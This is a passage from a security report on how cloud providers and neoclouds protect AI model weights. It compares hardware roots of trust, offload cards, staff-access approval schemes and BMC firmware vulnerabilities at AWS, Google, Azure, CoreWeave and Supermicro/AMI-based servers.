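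None of this helps with the boot ROM, which Google trusts implicitly and cannot change after manufacture. AWS has the same problem with Nitro's boot ROM and addressed it with mathematical proof. Published outside evidence on Titan includes NCC Group's *Google Android Cloud Backup/Restore* (2018), which reviewed a system that uses Titan to protect backup keys for Android phones. NCC Group found guards throughout the boot ROM code against attacks that disturb a chip's operation to make it skip an instruction. That is somewhat reassuring, but the review is eight years old and excluded supply-chain attacks.

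Google also plans for an attacker who only wants to destroy firmware. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024), its custom motherboards have separate wiring that connects the roots of trust, and the main root of trust stores backup firmware for the critical devices. This lets Google repair a machine even when its normal network and PCIe connections no longer work. In the latest designs, one working Titan chip is enough to rebuild everything else.

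### Making sure that the Titan chip is genuine

A counterfeit Titan could approve anything, so Google has to recognise its own chips. Each chip gets its identity at the factory that assembles and tests it, in a secure room with four cameras and nobody inside. A machine inserts the new chip into a fixture containing another Titan chip, called the Scribe. The new chip generates a random secret and burns it permanently into its own fuses. The Scribe receives the matching public key but not the secret, then signs the key and sends it to a Google database.

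When a server later joins Google's network, Google's systems check the chip's public key against that database. The Scribe keeps its own signing key only in volatile memory, so unplugging a Scribe to steal it would erase the key.

This protects against counterfeit chips, but less so against a flaw inserted into the design before manufacture. Savagaonkar and Porter say Google designed the logic in-house because of the risk of hardware backdoors. Neoclouds have no equivalent safeguard, because their roots of trust come from NVIDIA, processor makers or a server manufacturer.

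### Bare metal and other companies' boards

Like AWS, Google Cloud plans for a bare-metal tenant who hides code in one of the server's devices. Google says that Titan rejects unauthorised firmware, and that between bare-metal customers it power-cycles the whole machine and confirms that the measurements are as expected.

AWS's ban on firmware updates from the host is simpler than Google's approach, which relies on signatures backed by revocation. Google's approach should give much the same protection as long as Google has revoked the vulnerable versions. For a new tenant, the power cycle is the more important of Google's two defences, but Google describes it in one sentence and doesn't list the devices it covers. The devices that matter for AI servers are GPUs and network cards.

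Google's BMCs accept management connections only over two encrypted, authenticated protocols, TLS and Google's own ALTS. Some Google machines, such as the X4, use another company's board design, and their BMCs may not meet that standard. On X4 machines, Google's offload processors relay the management traffic, so Google does not depend on the outside design for authentication or network security. This matters for neoclouds because it shows that a provider can contain a commodity BMC by putting more secure hardware in front of it.

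### The Titanium cards and processors

Titanium has two kinds of offload hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium*. One is the Titanium adapter, a card in the server that runs network and storage functions in separate compartments, away from the tenant's software. The other is the Titanium offload processor (TOP). Google distributes TOPs throughout its data centres, so some of the work runs outside the server. AWS mostly runs the equivalent work on cards inside the server.

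The offload processors encrypt and authenticate data sent to storage and across the network. Google says that the machines with the disks never keep the encryption keys permanently. They request the keys from a key management service, which doesn't release them to a machine with the wrong firmware. An attacker who stole a disk or altered a storage server would therefore get only encrypted checkpoints.

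AWS documents step by step how a volume's key gets from its key service to one particular card. Google's general account of Titanium is less precise about where a readable key exists while a disk is in use. Google is more specific about one product, Confidential mode for Hyperdisk Balanced, which restricts the key to hardware-protected enclaves, isolated areas that the rest of the machine can't read. *Public Report* (Visinescu, 2024) describes NCC Group's review of that design, which set out to check that no readable key exists outside the enclaves elsewhere in the system. The review took ten person-days and covered only the design.

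Google also claims that the offload processors keep administrators out of customers' environments because data is available only through defined interfaces, but it explains little about how this works. Titan's contribution is easier to assess. It can sign log entries together with a counter that only goes up, so an employee with full control of a machine can't delete or change entries without leaving a gap.

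### Which Google GPU machines have Titanium

There is no single list that settles this. Google's Titanium page lists general-purpose, storage and scientific-computing machines and omits all of the A-series GPU machines, though an older copy of Google Cloud's *Titanium* included the A3 series. The clearest evidence is in the network documentation, where Google Cloud describes the cards in each machine:

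- The A4X and A4X Max each have two "Titanium smart NICs" (network interface cards), which provide 400 Gb/s for storage, management and the internet. These machines use NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips, and 18 of them make up a 72-GPU system.
- The A4 and A3 Ultra, with eight B200 or H200 GPUs, also have two smart network cards and 400 Gb/s. Google does not call these cards Titanium here. They are probably the same sort of hardware, but the documentation does not establish it.

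All four use NVIDIA's ConnectX cards for traffic between GPUs. Google calls its adapter for this traffic the "Titanium ML adapter", as in Google Cloud's announcement of the A4X Max. But the adapter in the A4X uses NVIDIA's ConnectX-7, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google launches A4X VMs powered by Nvidia GB200 NVL72*. TechRepublic's *Google Cloud Expands AI Infrastructure With Sixth-Gen TPUs* reports the same of the adapter that Google introduced alongside the A3 Ultra. The Titanium label on a GPU machine therefore doesn't prove that all its traffic passes through a card Google designed.

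On an A4X Max, the ConnectX cards provide 3,200 of the 3,600 Gb/s of network bandwidth (89%). AWS, by contrast, sends traffic between its GPU machines through Nitro cards. Google says customer data is encrypted when it crosses switches, but adds that some machine-learning infrastructure uses "proprietary transport security mechanisms", which it doesn't explain. A customer that splits a model across many Google machines should ask what protects the pieces in transit between them.

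The smaller share matters more for outright theft. On the A4 and A3 Ultra, the GPU network can't carry internet traffic, so a stolen copy has to leave through the general-purpose cards, where Google's network rules apply. Those cards are still fast. At the full 400 Gb/s, sending out a one-terabyte model would take 20 seconds.

Google Cloud offers the A4X Max only as bare metal, whereas it offers the A4X only as a virtual machine. A4X Max tenants receive the physical functions of the ConnectX-8 cards, which generally allow more control than the virtual functions A4X tenants receive. The local disks also connect through these cards. Elsewhere Google describes offload processors that clean up commands before they reach disks made by other companies, but it isn't clear whether this applies to the A4X Max. The machine's security therefore depends heavily on NVIDIA's signature checks and on how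 thoroughly Google inspects the cards and disks between tenants.

### TPUs

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it could in principle protect them more completely than NVIDIA's GPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says Google extended the Titanium security architecture to TPU hardware starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. Private AI Compute is a service that runs Gemini models on personal data from people's phones. Its TPU servers run only approved software, with checks that start from Titan, and nobody can open a command shell on them.

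Google paid NCC Group to examine the service. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report spending 100 person-days on the review, 21 of them on the overall architecture, including the hardened TPU platform. They did not examine the AMD-based confidential computing platform that the service's other servers use. They found several flaws, none of which they rated severe, and concluded that users get strong protection from a malicious insider. But Google as an organisation could still access the data if it chose to. Anderson and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, because some chip has to compute on readable data and Google built the chip.

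That conclusion applies to weights as much as to messages. But renting TPUs doesn't necessarily give a customer the Private AI Compute arrangement. Rented TPU machines are ordinary virtual machines on which the customer has full administrator rights, according to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*. That guide covers three TPU versions, including Trillium and its successor Ironwood, and does not mention Titanium. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), which covers the newest chips, doesn't mention it either. Rented TPUs from Trillium onwards very likely have the firmware checks, because Google says that the architecture covers the hardware, but the stricter rules on software and access are documented only for Google's own service.

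### What Apple required of Google

In June 2026, Apple began running part of Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone, on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Apple probably has as much bargaining power as any Google customer, so the conditions it set are good evidence of how much a careful tenant values Titan.

Apple uses Titan but doesn't rely on it alone. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* requires software attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent companies, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software beneath the virtual machines so that outsiders can inspect it. The remaining protection comes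 from confidential computing on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs.

Apple's measures are meant to protect what users send to a model, but they would also protect the model. They also give a customer the kind of evidence that Google keeps internal in its standard fleet checks. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say the work will benefit all Google Cloud customers, but they don't say when an ordinary GPU tenant could have the two independent roots of trust or the open host software.

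### Cerberus

Microsoft introduced Project Cerberus in 2017 as an addition to Project Olympus, its open server design. It hoped that the rest of the industry would adopt Cerberus as a standard. Like Titan, Cerberus is a separate microcontroller on the path to the firmware. It intercepts the host's access to flash over SPI, so that it can keep measuring the firmware and vouch for it, as Microsoft explains. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* describes what happens to the measurements:

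1. A file called the Platform Firmware Manifest lists the firmware versions that Microsoft has authorised for the server.
2. Cerberus checks the server's firmware against this list. Each chip has its own identity, with a certificate that leads back to Microsoft.
3. Cerberus sends a measurement of the platform to Azure's Host Attestation Service.
4. The service decides whether the server may join Azure and run customers' work.

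Google's sealed credentials work by withholding a key inside the machine, which has much the same effect as Microsoft's method of having a central service make the decision.

Cerberus can also request reports from peripherals about their firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open server designs, later wrote specifications for this arrangement. Its *OCP Security announces version 1.0 specs for Root of Trust* describes a main root of trust for the platform and a smaller one on every network card, disk or other device. The smaller one checks its device's firmware and reports to the main one. In a typical check, the main chip sends a random number, and the device returns a signed answer that combines this number with its firmware measurements. The random number stops a compromised device from replaying an answer recorded before it was compromised.

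This is the part of Cerberus that matters most on an AI server, which may have eight GPUs and ten network cards, each with its own firmware. It works only if the device has a root of trust that can respond, and the lack of one was the gap in Bolted's coverage in 2019. Microsoft says Cerberus measurements can validate "all peripherals", but it doesn't say which GPUs in Azure respond.

*Project Cerberus*, an online comparison with Boot Guard, describes one weakness of a separate chip. Boot Guard runs inside the processor and can withstand an attack on the board's wiring better than an external chip can. Cerberus, however, protects the BMC and other firmware that Boot Guard does not cover, and Titan involves the same tradeoff.

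### NIST SP 800-193

When it launched the project, Microsoft described Cerberus as compliant with NIST SP 800-193, the US standards agency's firmware guidelines. Under these guidelines, a machine should protect its firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur and recover by restoring a good copy. For these purposes, Cerberus controls access to the flash, compares its contents with the manifest and has a defined recovery procedure.

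Microsoft's claim that it is "compliant" is its own judgment, because NIST publishes these guidelines but doesn't certify products against them. In 2017 the claim referred to a draft, which NIST finalized in 2018. The guidelines cover only firmware, so a server could follow them fully while an employee read a tenant's weights from memory.

### Hydra, the newer design

Microsoft's more recent servers have a BMC called Hydra with a built-in root of trust, according to a 2025 Microsoft article on Azure's hardware. Hydra sits on a separate control module, and its root of trust authenticates and measures the BMC's firmware and restricts access to it. Microsoft also says that hardware protects all management interfaces.

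Hydra appears to take over at least part of Cerberus's job, but Microsoft's article doesn't mention Cerberus or call Hydra its successor. Microsoft's Cerberus page still describes the older chip in the present tense, so Azure presumably has both, with Cerberus in older servers. Putting the root of trust inside the BMC removes a connection that an attacker could tamper with, but it also means that a serious flaw in that one chip could affect both the root of trust and server management. Microsoft has not publicly explained how it weighed this tradeoff.

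### Azure Boost and the Azure Integrated HSM

Azure Boost moves control services off the host's processors and onto a dedicated controller, so Microsoft's management software and the tenant's software run on different hardware. The controller also manages the server's access to Azure, which is limited to machines with an approved configuration. The Nitro Controller has broadly the same role. But Microsoft's article covers its controller in two short paragraphs, without describing the start-up order, how commands reach the controller or what an employee could do there. AWS's account of Nitro can be assessed because it includes those details.

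The Azure Integrated HSM has a narrower purpose. A hardware security module, or HSM, holds encryption keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Cloud companies usually run HSMs as a central service, so a program has to either send each request over the network or keep a copy of the key in the host's memory, where an intruder could steal it. Microsoft's chip puts an HSM inside the server itself, so programs can use a key without a network request and without copying the key into memory.

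Like the Nitro cards, the chip keeps keys out of reach of an intruder on the host. The intruder could still use the chip to decrypt a developer's checkpoints, but only during the intrusion.

Microsoft says it designed the chip to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Level 3 requires tamper resistance, authentication of each user and automatic erasure of keys. Microsoft doesn't say in its article that the chip has been certified.

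The status of both parts in 2026 is hard to determine. Microsoft announced the Integrated HSM in November 2024 and planned to install it in every new server from 2025. The later article describes it and Azure Boost as working parts of Azure, but does not list the servers, GPU or otherwise, that have them. A developer negotiating for GPUs on Azure should get written confirmation of whether the specific machine has them.

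### The three companies' offload cards

In the table, "detailed" means the company has published the mechanism, and "asserted" means it has published little more than the claim.

| | AWS Nitro | Google Titanium | Azure Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the host | Networking, storage, control and monitoring (detailed) | Networking, storage and encryption, partly to processors elsewhere in the data centre (detailed in outline) | Control services (asserted) |
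| Where keys live | In the volatile memory of the Nitro cards (detailed) | Never permanently on the machines with the disks (asserted); only in enclaves for Confidential Hyperdisk (detailed) | In the Integrated HSM, on servers that have one (asserted) |
| Bare metal | Yes; the host cannot write firmware (detailed) | Yes, including the A4X Max; firmware check between customers (asserted) | Not covered in Microsoft's article |
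| Independent review | NCC Group reviewed the architecture in 2023 | NCC Group reviewed related systems in 2018, 2024 and 2025, but not the cards on rented GPU servers | Microsoft names no review of Azure Boost |
| GPU servers covered | Every type added since the start of 2018, including the P7 (detailed) | A4X and A4X Max (detailed); A4 and A3 Ultra probably; NVIDIA cards carry GPU-to-GPU traffic on all four | No list in Microsoft's article |

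## Removing staff access to cloud hosts

Offload cards keep most of the provider's software off the processor that runs the tenant's work, but they do not by themselves keep out the provider's staff, who have to repair servers, install patches and diagnose crashes. Engineers usually do this by logging in to the host over SSH, a protocol for running commands on a remote computer, as root, the unrestricted administrator account. Root access lets them read the logs that explain a fault, but it also lets them read the host's memory and every unlocked disk, so they can copy the model weights.

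Google Cloud staff most often see customer data when handling customers' support tickets. Other reasons are outages, legal demands and reviews of suspected abuse, such as malware mining bitcoin on a customer's virtual machine.

To remove staff logins, a provider needs another way to do each job that staff log in for. Restarting a server requires only a narrow command that a program can check and log, and that returns no customer data. Patching without a login requires live updates. AWS can replace the whole running Nitro Hypervisor while customers' virtual machines stay up. Customers can do some of the debugging themselves, since AWS gives them a serial console for start-up and networking problems. Staff can often just replace broken hardware. CoreWeave automatically detects faulty servers, stops sending them new work and replaces the failed parts. It also advises customers to save checkpoints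 regularly so that they can tolerate losing a machine.

That leaves the subtle bugs that appear only on a live server, and these are the main practical argument for keeping a login.

### AWS's no-login claim

AWS claims that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's server, or read data on its encrypted disks and volumes. Even the most privileged operators can only use a limited set of administrative APIs (commands that one program sends to another), none of which returns customer data. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that there is no equivalent of a root user.

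AWS says that because of this restriction, its staff sometimes can't debug a subtle problem on the server where it occurs. They then have to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce it on special Nitro hardware outside the production fleet. This is some evidence that the restriction is real, since a company with a secret emergency login would have less need for such hardware.

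### NCC Group's review

AWS commissioned NCC Group to review these claims in late 2022, and NCC Group published the result on 3 May 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report, found that the design fully supported all seven:

1. No employee can log in to the host. The design has no shell or similar tool for running arbitrary commands, and no way to turn one on or install one.
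2. No administrative API can reach customer content on the host. Nor can any API move the content somewhere more exposed or weaken its protection.
3. No employee can reach customer content on the server's own disks or on encrypted EBS volumes. Customers can still choose unencrypted volumes, which the claim leaves out.
4. No employee can read encrypted data crossing the network. Staff can't obtain the keys or switch the encryption off.
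5. The APIs always require authentication and authorisation. Operators use tokens that expire quickly and work only for particular resources, and quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period.
6. AWS always logs use of the APIs, including failed attempts, and monitors the logs continuously.
7. Hosts run only tested, signed software that arrives through an authorised deployment service. No employee can put code on them directly.

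The design also rules out one-off patches for a single server and emergency procedures for bypassing the controls. Many access policies have such an emergency exception. Redford and Kuan concluded that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure, in that they might take some servers offline but couldn't read what was on them.

NCC Group reached these conclusions from documents, screen-sharing and interviews with senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer. It did no practical testing. The hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, their firmware and software, and the physical security of the data centres were out of scope. Redford and Kuan say they can't vouch that what AWS told them is accurate or that the real system matches the design.

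A review like this can catch a design flaw, such as an API that returns memory contents, but not a debugging port left open or a bug in the code that checks tokens. This one is also more than three years old, so it doesn't cover the Isolation Engine or the P7 UltraServers.

The seventh claim is probably the most important, because AWS can update the software on every host. The hosts will have no login only as long as AWS never releases software that contains one. Redford and Kuan thought that even a malicious Nitro developer could not slip an unauthorised function through the release process, so their review is decent evidence of protection against a dishonest employee. But they give no assurance about later changes to design or policy, such as AWS deciding to add a way in or a government ordering it to.

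### The clause in AWS's service terms

AWS also wrote the claim into its customer contract when the report came out, as Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge* recorded. The clause is now section 96 of the service terms, last updated on 11 May 2026. In it, AWS states that its personnel have no access to customers' content on Nitro servers, and no technical means to "read, copy, extract, modify, or otherwise access" it there or on attached encrypted EBS volumes.

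This clause is stronger than a white paper because a customer could sue over a false statement in a contract. But it covers only EC2 servers and encrypted EBS volumes, not a checkpoint in another AWS storage service. It also specifies no remedy. A developer whose weights had leaked would have to show that AWS staff were responsible, and would probably need AWS's own logs to prove it.

### Approval by the customer

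Microsoft and Google also bar staff from customer data by default, but both keep procedures for letting them in. Microsoft gives its staff no accounts on customers' virtual machines and grants temporary access when a support case needs it. Customer Lockbox for Azure adds the customer's consent. Microsoft describes how a typical request proceeds:

1. A customer opens a support ticket, and the engineer can't solve the problem with ordinary tools and the data that the service generates.
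2. The engineer asks an internal system for higher permissions. It checks the scope of the request and how the engineer has signed in, and may require a manager's approval.
3. If the work requires direct access to customer data, Microsoft emails the customer's designated approvers.
4. An approver accepts or refuses. Acceptance gives the engineer access for the period stated in the request.

Google's Access Transparency gives the customer a log of what Google's staff did with its data, and a separate product, Access Approval, requests the customer's consent before staff access the data. The table's sources are Microsoft's description and Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* and *Access Transparency exclusions*.

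| | Azure Customer Lockbox | Google Access Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the customer's approval | Direct access by Microsoft engineers to customer data in supported services, including virtual machines and storage | Access by Google staff to customer data in the supported services that the customer has enrolled |
| Does not need it | Emergencies, including security and abuse investigations; accidental exposure; legal demands | Urgent outages; access that the law forbids Google to disclose; Google's automated systems; access that does not target customer data |
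| If the customer does not answer | The request expires after four days | Google gets no access, unless it approves the request automatically because of an outage |

Both products are optional. Lockbox is free but requires an Azure support plan, so customers who buy their support from another company may not be able to use it (Miller, 2026, *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*).

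The emergency exceptions are the biggest weakness for model weights. Microsoft says that such events are rare and that most don't require customer data. But the technical route still exists, and an attacker who had taken over the right engineer's account would try to use it. Google logs its automatic approvals. It turns them off for customers who buy either of two data sovereignty products, one of which is EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications, but this removes only part of the exception.

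Accidental exposure is probably a minor risk for model weights. Microsoft gives the example of an engineer who captures network traffic while fixing a fault and happens to see customer data. If the tenant encrypts its traffic, the capture is of little use to a thief.

Google's exception for automated systems covers software rather than people, and Google requires several people to review that software before it runs. Here Google and AWS both rely on a release process that no single employee can subvert. Log coverage also varies between Google's services. Google Cloud's *Supported services* warns that the log does not always record staff access to data in the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

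Miller advises Azure customers to manage their own encryption keys first and to treat Lockbox as an addition. Google offers a similar option, in which the customer keeps the keys outside Google and must approve their use before staff can decrypt stored data. This protects a stored checkpoint well but does much less for a running model.

### What CoreWeave documents

CoreWeave runs customers' work through Kubernetes, software that distributes containers across many servers. As of July 2026, CoreWeave's *Support access management* says employees sometimes need SSH access to a customer's physical servers for network diagnostics and other troubleshooting. They typically log in to an account with sudo, which lets them run commands as root.

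Customers can ask CoreWeave to require their approval for every such login. Requests expire if nobody answers within two hours. Unlike Microsoft and Google, CoreWeave lists no exception for emergencies. If the approval system is down, its staff ask for written approval through Slack or email. For access to the Kubernetes cluster rather than the servers, CoreWeave offers a full-access role and a read-only role that excludes stored passwords and keys.

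On paper this is stricter about consent than Lockbox. But the customer is consenting to a great deal. An approved login lasts eight hours by default, or 28,800 seconds. At 80 seconds per terabyte over a 100 Gb/s link, that is enough for

28,800 ÷ 80 = 360 copies.

CoreWeave records the commands its employee types, but supplies the record on request, with a 24-hour turnaround. A cautious customer would move its work off the server and clear the disks before approving the employee's login. This is practical for a broken machine, but not for a fault that appears only while the model is running.

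The feature covers the Kubernetes cluster and SSH access to the servers. CoreWeave does not list BMCs or its storage systems as covered. CoreWeave builds the operating system image and drivers for each server. Customers choose when to install a new image, except that CoreWeave moves them off end-of-life versions. An employee who could tamper with an image would not need to request a login. CoreWeave presumably has internal checks against such tampering, as AWS and Google do.

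### One key for every server in a cluster

Requiring consent does not keep a provider out if it already holds a key to every machine. SSH lets in anyone who has the private key that matches a public key on the server. Nanos and colleagues found such a key on one cluster in their 2026 tests. The provider, which they do not name, confirmed that the key was its own and that it had also set up shared root logins across the cluster.

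This provider had also misconfigured the isolation of the cluster's backend network. It said one network key was missing because it had rushed to hand over the machines and had not finished preparing them for production. The same haste might explain the root key, but the provider did not say so. The tests covered 32 clusters from 25 providers, and one published case isn't enough to tell how common the practice is. Nanos and colleagues list a related fault among their common examples of bad design: provider employees can get privileged access to tenants' logs and dashboards without asking the tenant.

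On AWS, by contrast, a stolen operator token would expire quickly, work only for certain machines and be unable to open a shell. The neocloud's key had none of these limits. A neocloud can fix this without custom chips, because short-lived credentials, separate keys for each tenant and a gateway that records sessions are all available as ordinary software. CoreWeave already uses one such product, Teleport.

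### Bare metal with read-only access for the provider

Frontier labs, which generally rent bare metal and limit the operator to read-only access, can avoid this problem. They control the operating system and can delete any account or key the provider left there. They can also check for themselves that none remain, which no AWS customer can do for a Nitro host.

Read-only access stops an operator from changing anything, but stealing the weights only requires reading them. The arrangement therefore protects the weights only if the operator's view is limited to data such as temperatures, error counts and network health, with no access to files or memory.

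The provider also keeps control of the BMC and the firmware. A dishonest employee who can use the BMC of a server that a lab has otherwise locked down would see a login prompt on the remote console but wouldn't have the password. The employee could get around the prompt by restarting the server from another disk image, but that would end the running job, and the lab's disks would be unreadable if the lab had encrypted them and kept the keys elsewhere. A patient employee would instead try to alter the firmware, wait for the lab to start the server normally and take the weights once they were in memory. Signature checks make this difficult but not impossible.

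The lab can defend itself by treating every unexpected restart as a possible attack and by releasing its disk keys only after attestation, as Bolted did. However, attestation covers only the parts whose state can be verified.

A neocloud could get closer to AWS's design by barring staff from using BMCs directly. A small service in front of them would accept a few commands, such as restarting a server, reading its sensors or installing approved firmware, and would refuse remote consoles and disk images. Two people would have to approve any exception. For most employees, this would work much like Nitro's administrative APIs.

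Routing BMC access through a service would not stop the administrators of that service or of the management network. Unlike a BMC behind a Nitro Controller, a commodity BMC has an ordinary network port, so someone who controls the switch it connects to can bypass the service. Bare metal with a well-run management network can therefore keep out nearly all of a neocloud's staff, but a few people will still have access through the BMC. To protect the model weights from them too, a lab would need confidential computing.

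## Management controllers in Supermicro and other commodity servers

The BMC is often the best remaining way into a server that a lab has otherwise locked down. AWS firewalls each BMC and puts its own hardware in front of it. A commodity server depends much more on the BMC's own firmware to check logins and refuse altered updates. In 2025, researchers showed that Supermicro's BMCs could accept altered firmware as genuine, and that AMI's MegaRAC, the BMC firmware in many other companies' servers, could let outsiders in without a password.

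### How Supermicro's BMC checked an update

To update the BMC, an administrator uploads an image file that contains the new firmware. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, a report for the firmware security company Binarly, describes how the BMC decides whether to install it:

1. The BMC takes a public key from the firmware it is already running, and a signature from the new image.
2. It reads a table inside the new image. The table lists the image's regions, such as the bootloader (the first code to run) and the kernel (the core of the operating system). The BMC joins the signed regions together and calculates a fingerprint of them.
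3. It uses the key to check the signature against the fingerprint. If they match, it installs the image.

The cryptography in step 3 is standard and strong. The mistake is in step 2, because the table comes from the file that the BMC is checking. Whoever supplies the file can change the table so that the BMC fingerprints a genuine copy of Supermicro's code, and put altered code in the location that will actually run. The signature then matches, even though Supermicro never signed the code that runs.

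An attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC or must trick an administrator into installing the image. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* gives one of these flaws a severity of 7.2 out of 10, and the need for high privileges lowers the score. Someone with those rights can already restart the server and open its console. Altered firmware also lets them keep their access after the provider changes the stolen password and reinstalls the operating system.

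### Three rounds of repairs

NVIDIA's offensive security team found the first of these flaws, listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2024-10237. The team had examined BMC firmware before, in NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, which reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. Supermicro released a fix for CVE-2024-10237 in January 2025. Binarly got around it in May and found a similar fault in a separate version of the check that other Supermicro boards use. Supermicro fixed both in September, and Binarly got around both fixes in October, according to a timeline in *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026), a conference talk that shares its title with Ivanov's report.

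| Flaw | Fix released | What was wrong | Defeats the BMC's root of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | The BMC believed whatever table the image contained | Not shown |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | The first fix limited what the table could list, but the BMC could still read a substitute table | Not shown |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | The second version of the check also believed the image's table | Yes |
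| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | The next fix checked the table's position but dropped the earlier limits on its contents | Not shown |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | The BMC still did not confirm that the table it read was the one Supermicro had signed | Yes |

The early fixes blocked Binarly's and NVIDIA's particular examples but did not correct the underlying fault: the signature did not reliably cover the table in use. The January 2026 fixes correct it. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, examined the new code for both versions of the check and concluded that Supermicro had fixed the vulnerability, after a year and three release cycles.

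Binarly tested two motherboards, the X12STW-F and the X13SEM-F, not eight-GPU servers. But many Supermicro products share the same code, and Binarly's Alex Matrosov said the September flaws affected machines in AI data centres, as reported in Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*. A customer should ask which firmware version its servers run and whether it includes the January 2026 fix for their model.

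### Why the root of trust did not help

According to Supermicro's documentation, the X13SEM-F has a root of trust for its BMC firmware, but Binarly installed an altered image on the board and its modified kernel ran. This worked because the board checks only the bootloader at start-up and relies on the update check to have kept bad kernels out.

Binarly had earlier found that the board checked parts of the image during start-up with test keys, which were never meant for finished products. Supermicro replied that a further check used production keys. CVE-2025-6198 is a flaw in that kind of further check, and Ivanov reasonably concludes that Supermicro has to secure every step, since any one of them may fail.

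Binarly still objects that Supermicro's January 2026 fixes did not replace the signing keys, so old, vulnerable firmware still carries a valid signature. It also objects that the new checks reject the old images only because they happen to be laid out differently, and Matrosov and Pagani warn that the problem could return. Binarly would prefer new keys, which would make the old signatures invalid.

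The other complaint is that on the X13SEM-F, Supermicro put the new validation in the BMC's main operating system, where an attacker who already has root access to the BMC could bypass it. The original check ran in OP-TEE, a protected environment separate from that operating system. Ivanov could find no clear reason for Supermicro's choice. It may not matter much against an outsider with a stolen web password, but it weakens the defence against an attacker who has gained root access.

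### How a tenant could get administrator rights

Requiring BMC administrator rights gives limited protection on bare metal, because the host can usually send commands to its BMC through an internal channel without a password. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) explains that an administrator on the host, such as a bare-metal tenant, may be able to use this channel to create a BMC account, change a BMC password or install firmware. Moore notes that bare-metal providers disable the channel for this reason. A customer should ask whether its provider has done so on every server.

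A flaw called Pantsdown, public since 2019, gave software on some hosts direct access to the BMC's memory through connections built into the chip. Three years later, researchers at the security company Eclypsium found it in servers from QCT. Vumetric's *Critical 'Pantsdown' BMC Vulnerability Affects QCT Servers Used in Data Centers* (2022) reports that an attacker on such a server could move to its BMC, then to the management network and possibly to other servers.

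Attackers can also get in over the network by guessing a password. Many BMCs still use IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers. IPMI 2.0 requires the BMC to send a value calculated from the account's password to anyone who tries to log in, before they have authenticated. An attacker can then test guesses against that value on their own computer, where no lockout applies. Dan Farmer published this weakness in 2013. It is part of the specification, so a patch can't remove it without breaking the protocol. Moore's team obtained these values from 47% of the management devices in a sample of private networks (61,817 of 130,448). The value is nearly useless to an attacker if the password is long and random, but they may be able to guess a short factory password in seconds.

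### The AMI MegaRAC login bypass

In the second case, the attacker needed no administrator rights. CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC that Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025, let an attacker bypass the login over the network and create an administrator account without credentials, according to The Stack. Its severity score is 10.0, the maximum.

SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reported at the time that Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also lists NetApp systems, and The Stack adds Gigabyte and Siemens. Some Dell and NVIDIA products also use AMI's BMC firmware, but that alone does not show that they had this flaw.

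Eclypsium found a little over 1,000 MegaRAC controllers on the open internet, out of millions in use. Most of the others are on private networks, which an attacker must first get access to. If a neocloud's tenants can reach its BMC network, every tenant already has that access. Nanos and colleagues found such networks in their 2026 tests.

On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA gave federal agencies until 16 July to fix it or stop using the affected products, but the deadline did not bind private cloud companies. The catalogue entry gives no details of the attacks.

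### From AMI to the server

AMI had a fix ready when the flaw became public, but AMI can't install anything on a cloud provider's servers. The fix has to go through at least three companies:

1. AMI corrects MegaRAC. The corrected versions are 12.7 and 13.5.
2. Each server maker puts AMI's correction into its own firmware, tests it on its own boards and publishes an update for each affected model.
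3. The cloud provider tests the update and installs it on every affected server, including servers that tenants are using.

Each step can take weeks or months, and the flaw is public throughout. HPE and Lenovo published advisories early, but Maruccia warned in *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* that months later there was still no guarantee that every maker had released a patch. A provider stuck at step 2 can restrict access to the BMC, but it usually can't write the fix because it has neither the source code nor the key to sign a new image.

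The last step, installing the fix, can be the slowest. In one campaign against HP servers, attackers used a flaw that HP had fixed four years earlier, according to Ars Technica. Often neither the hardware team nor the security team is clearly responsible for BMC firmware, and InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) advises companies to decide who is. Big operators may also learn of flaws earlier. Cloudflare heard about new flaws in its BMC software from a vendor it trusted, according to Chamorro and Weekly's *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*. A small neocloud without such contacts may read the public advisory at the same time as attackers do.

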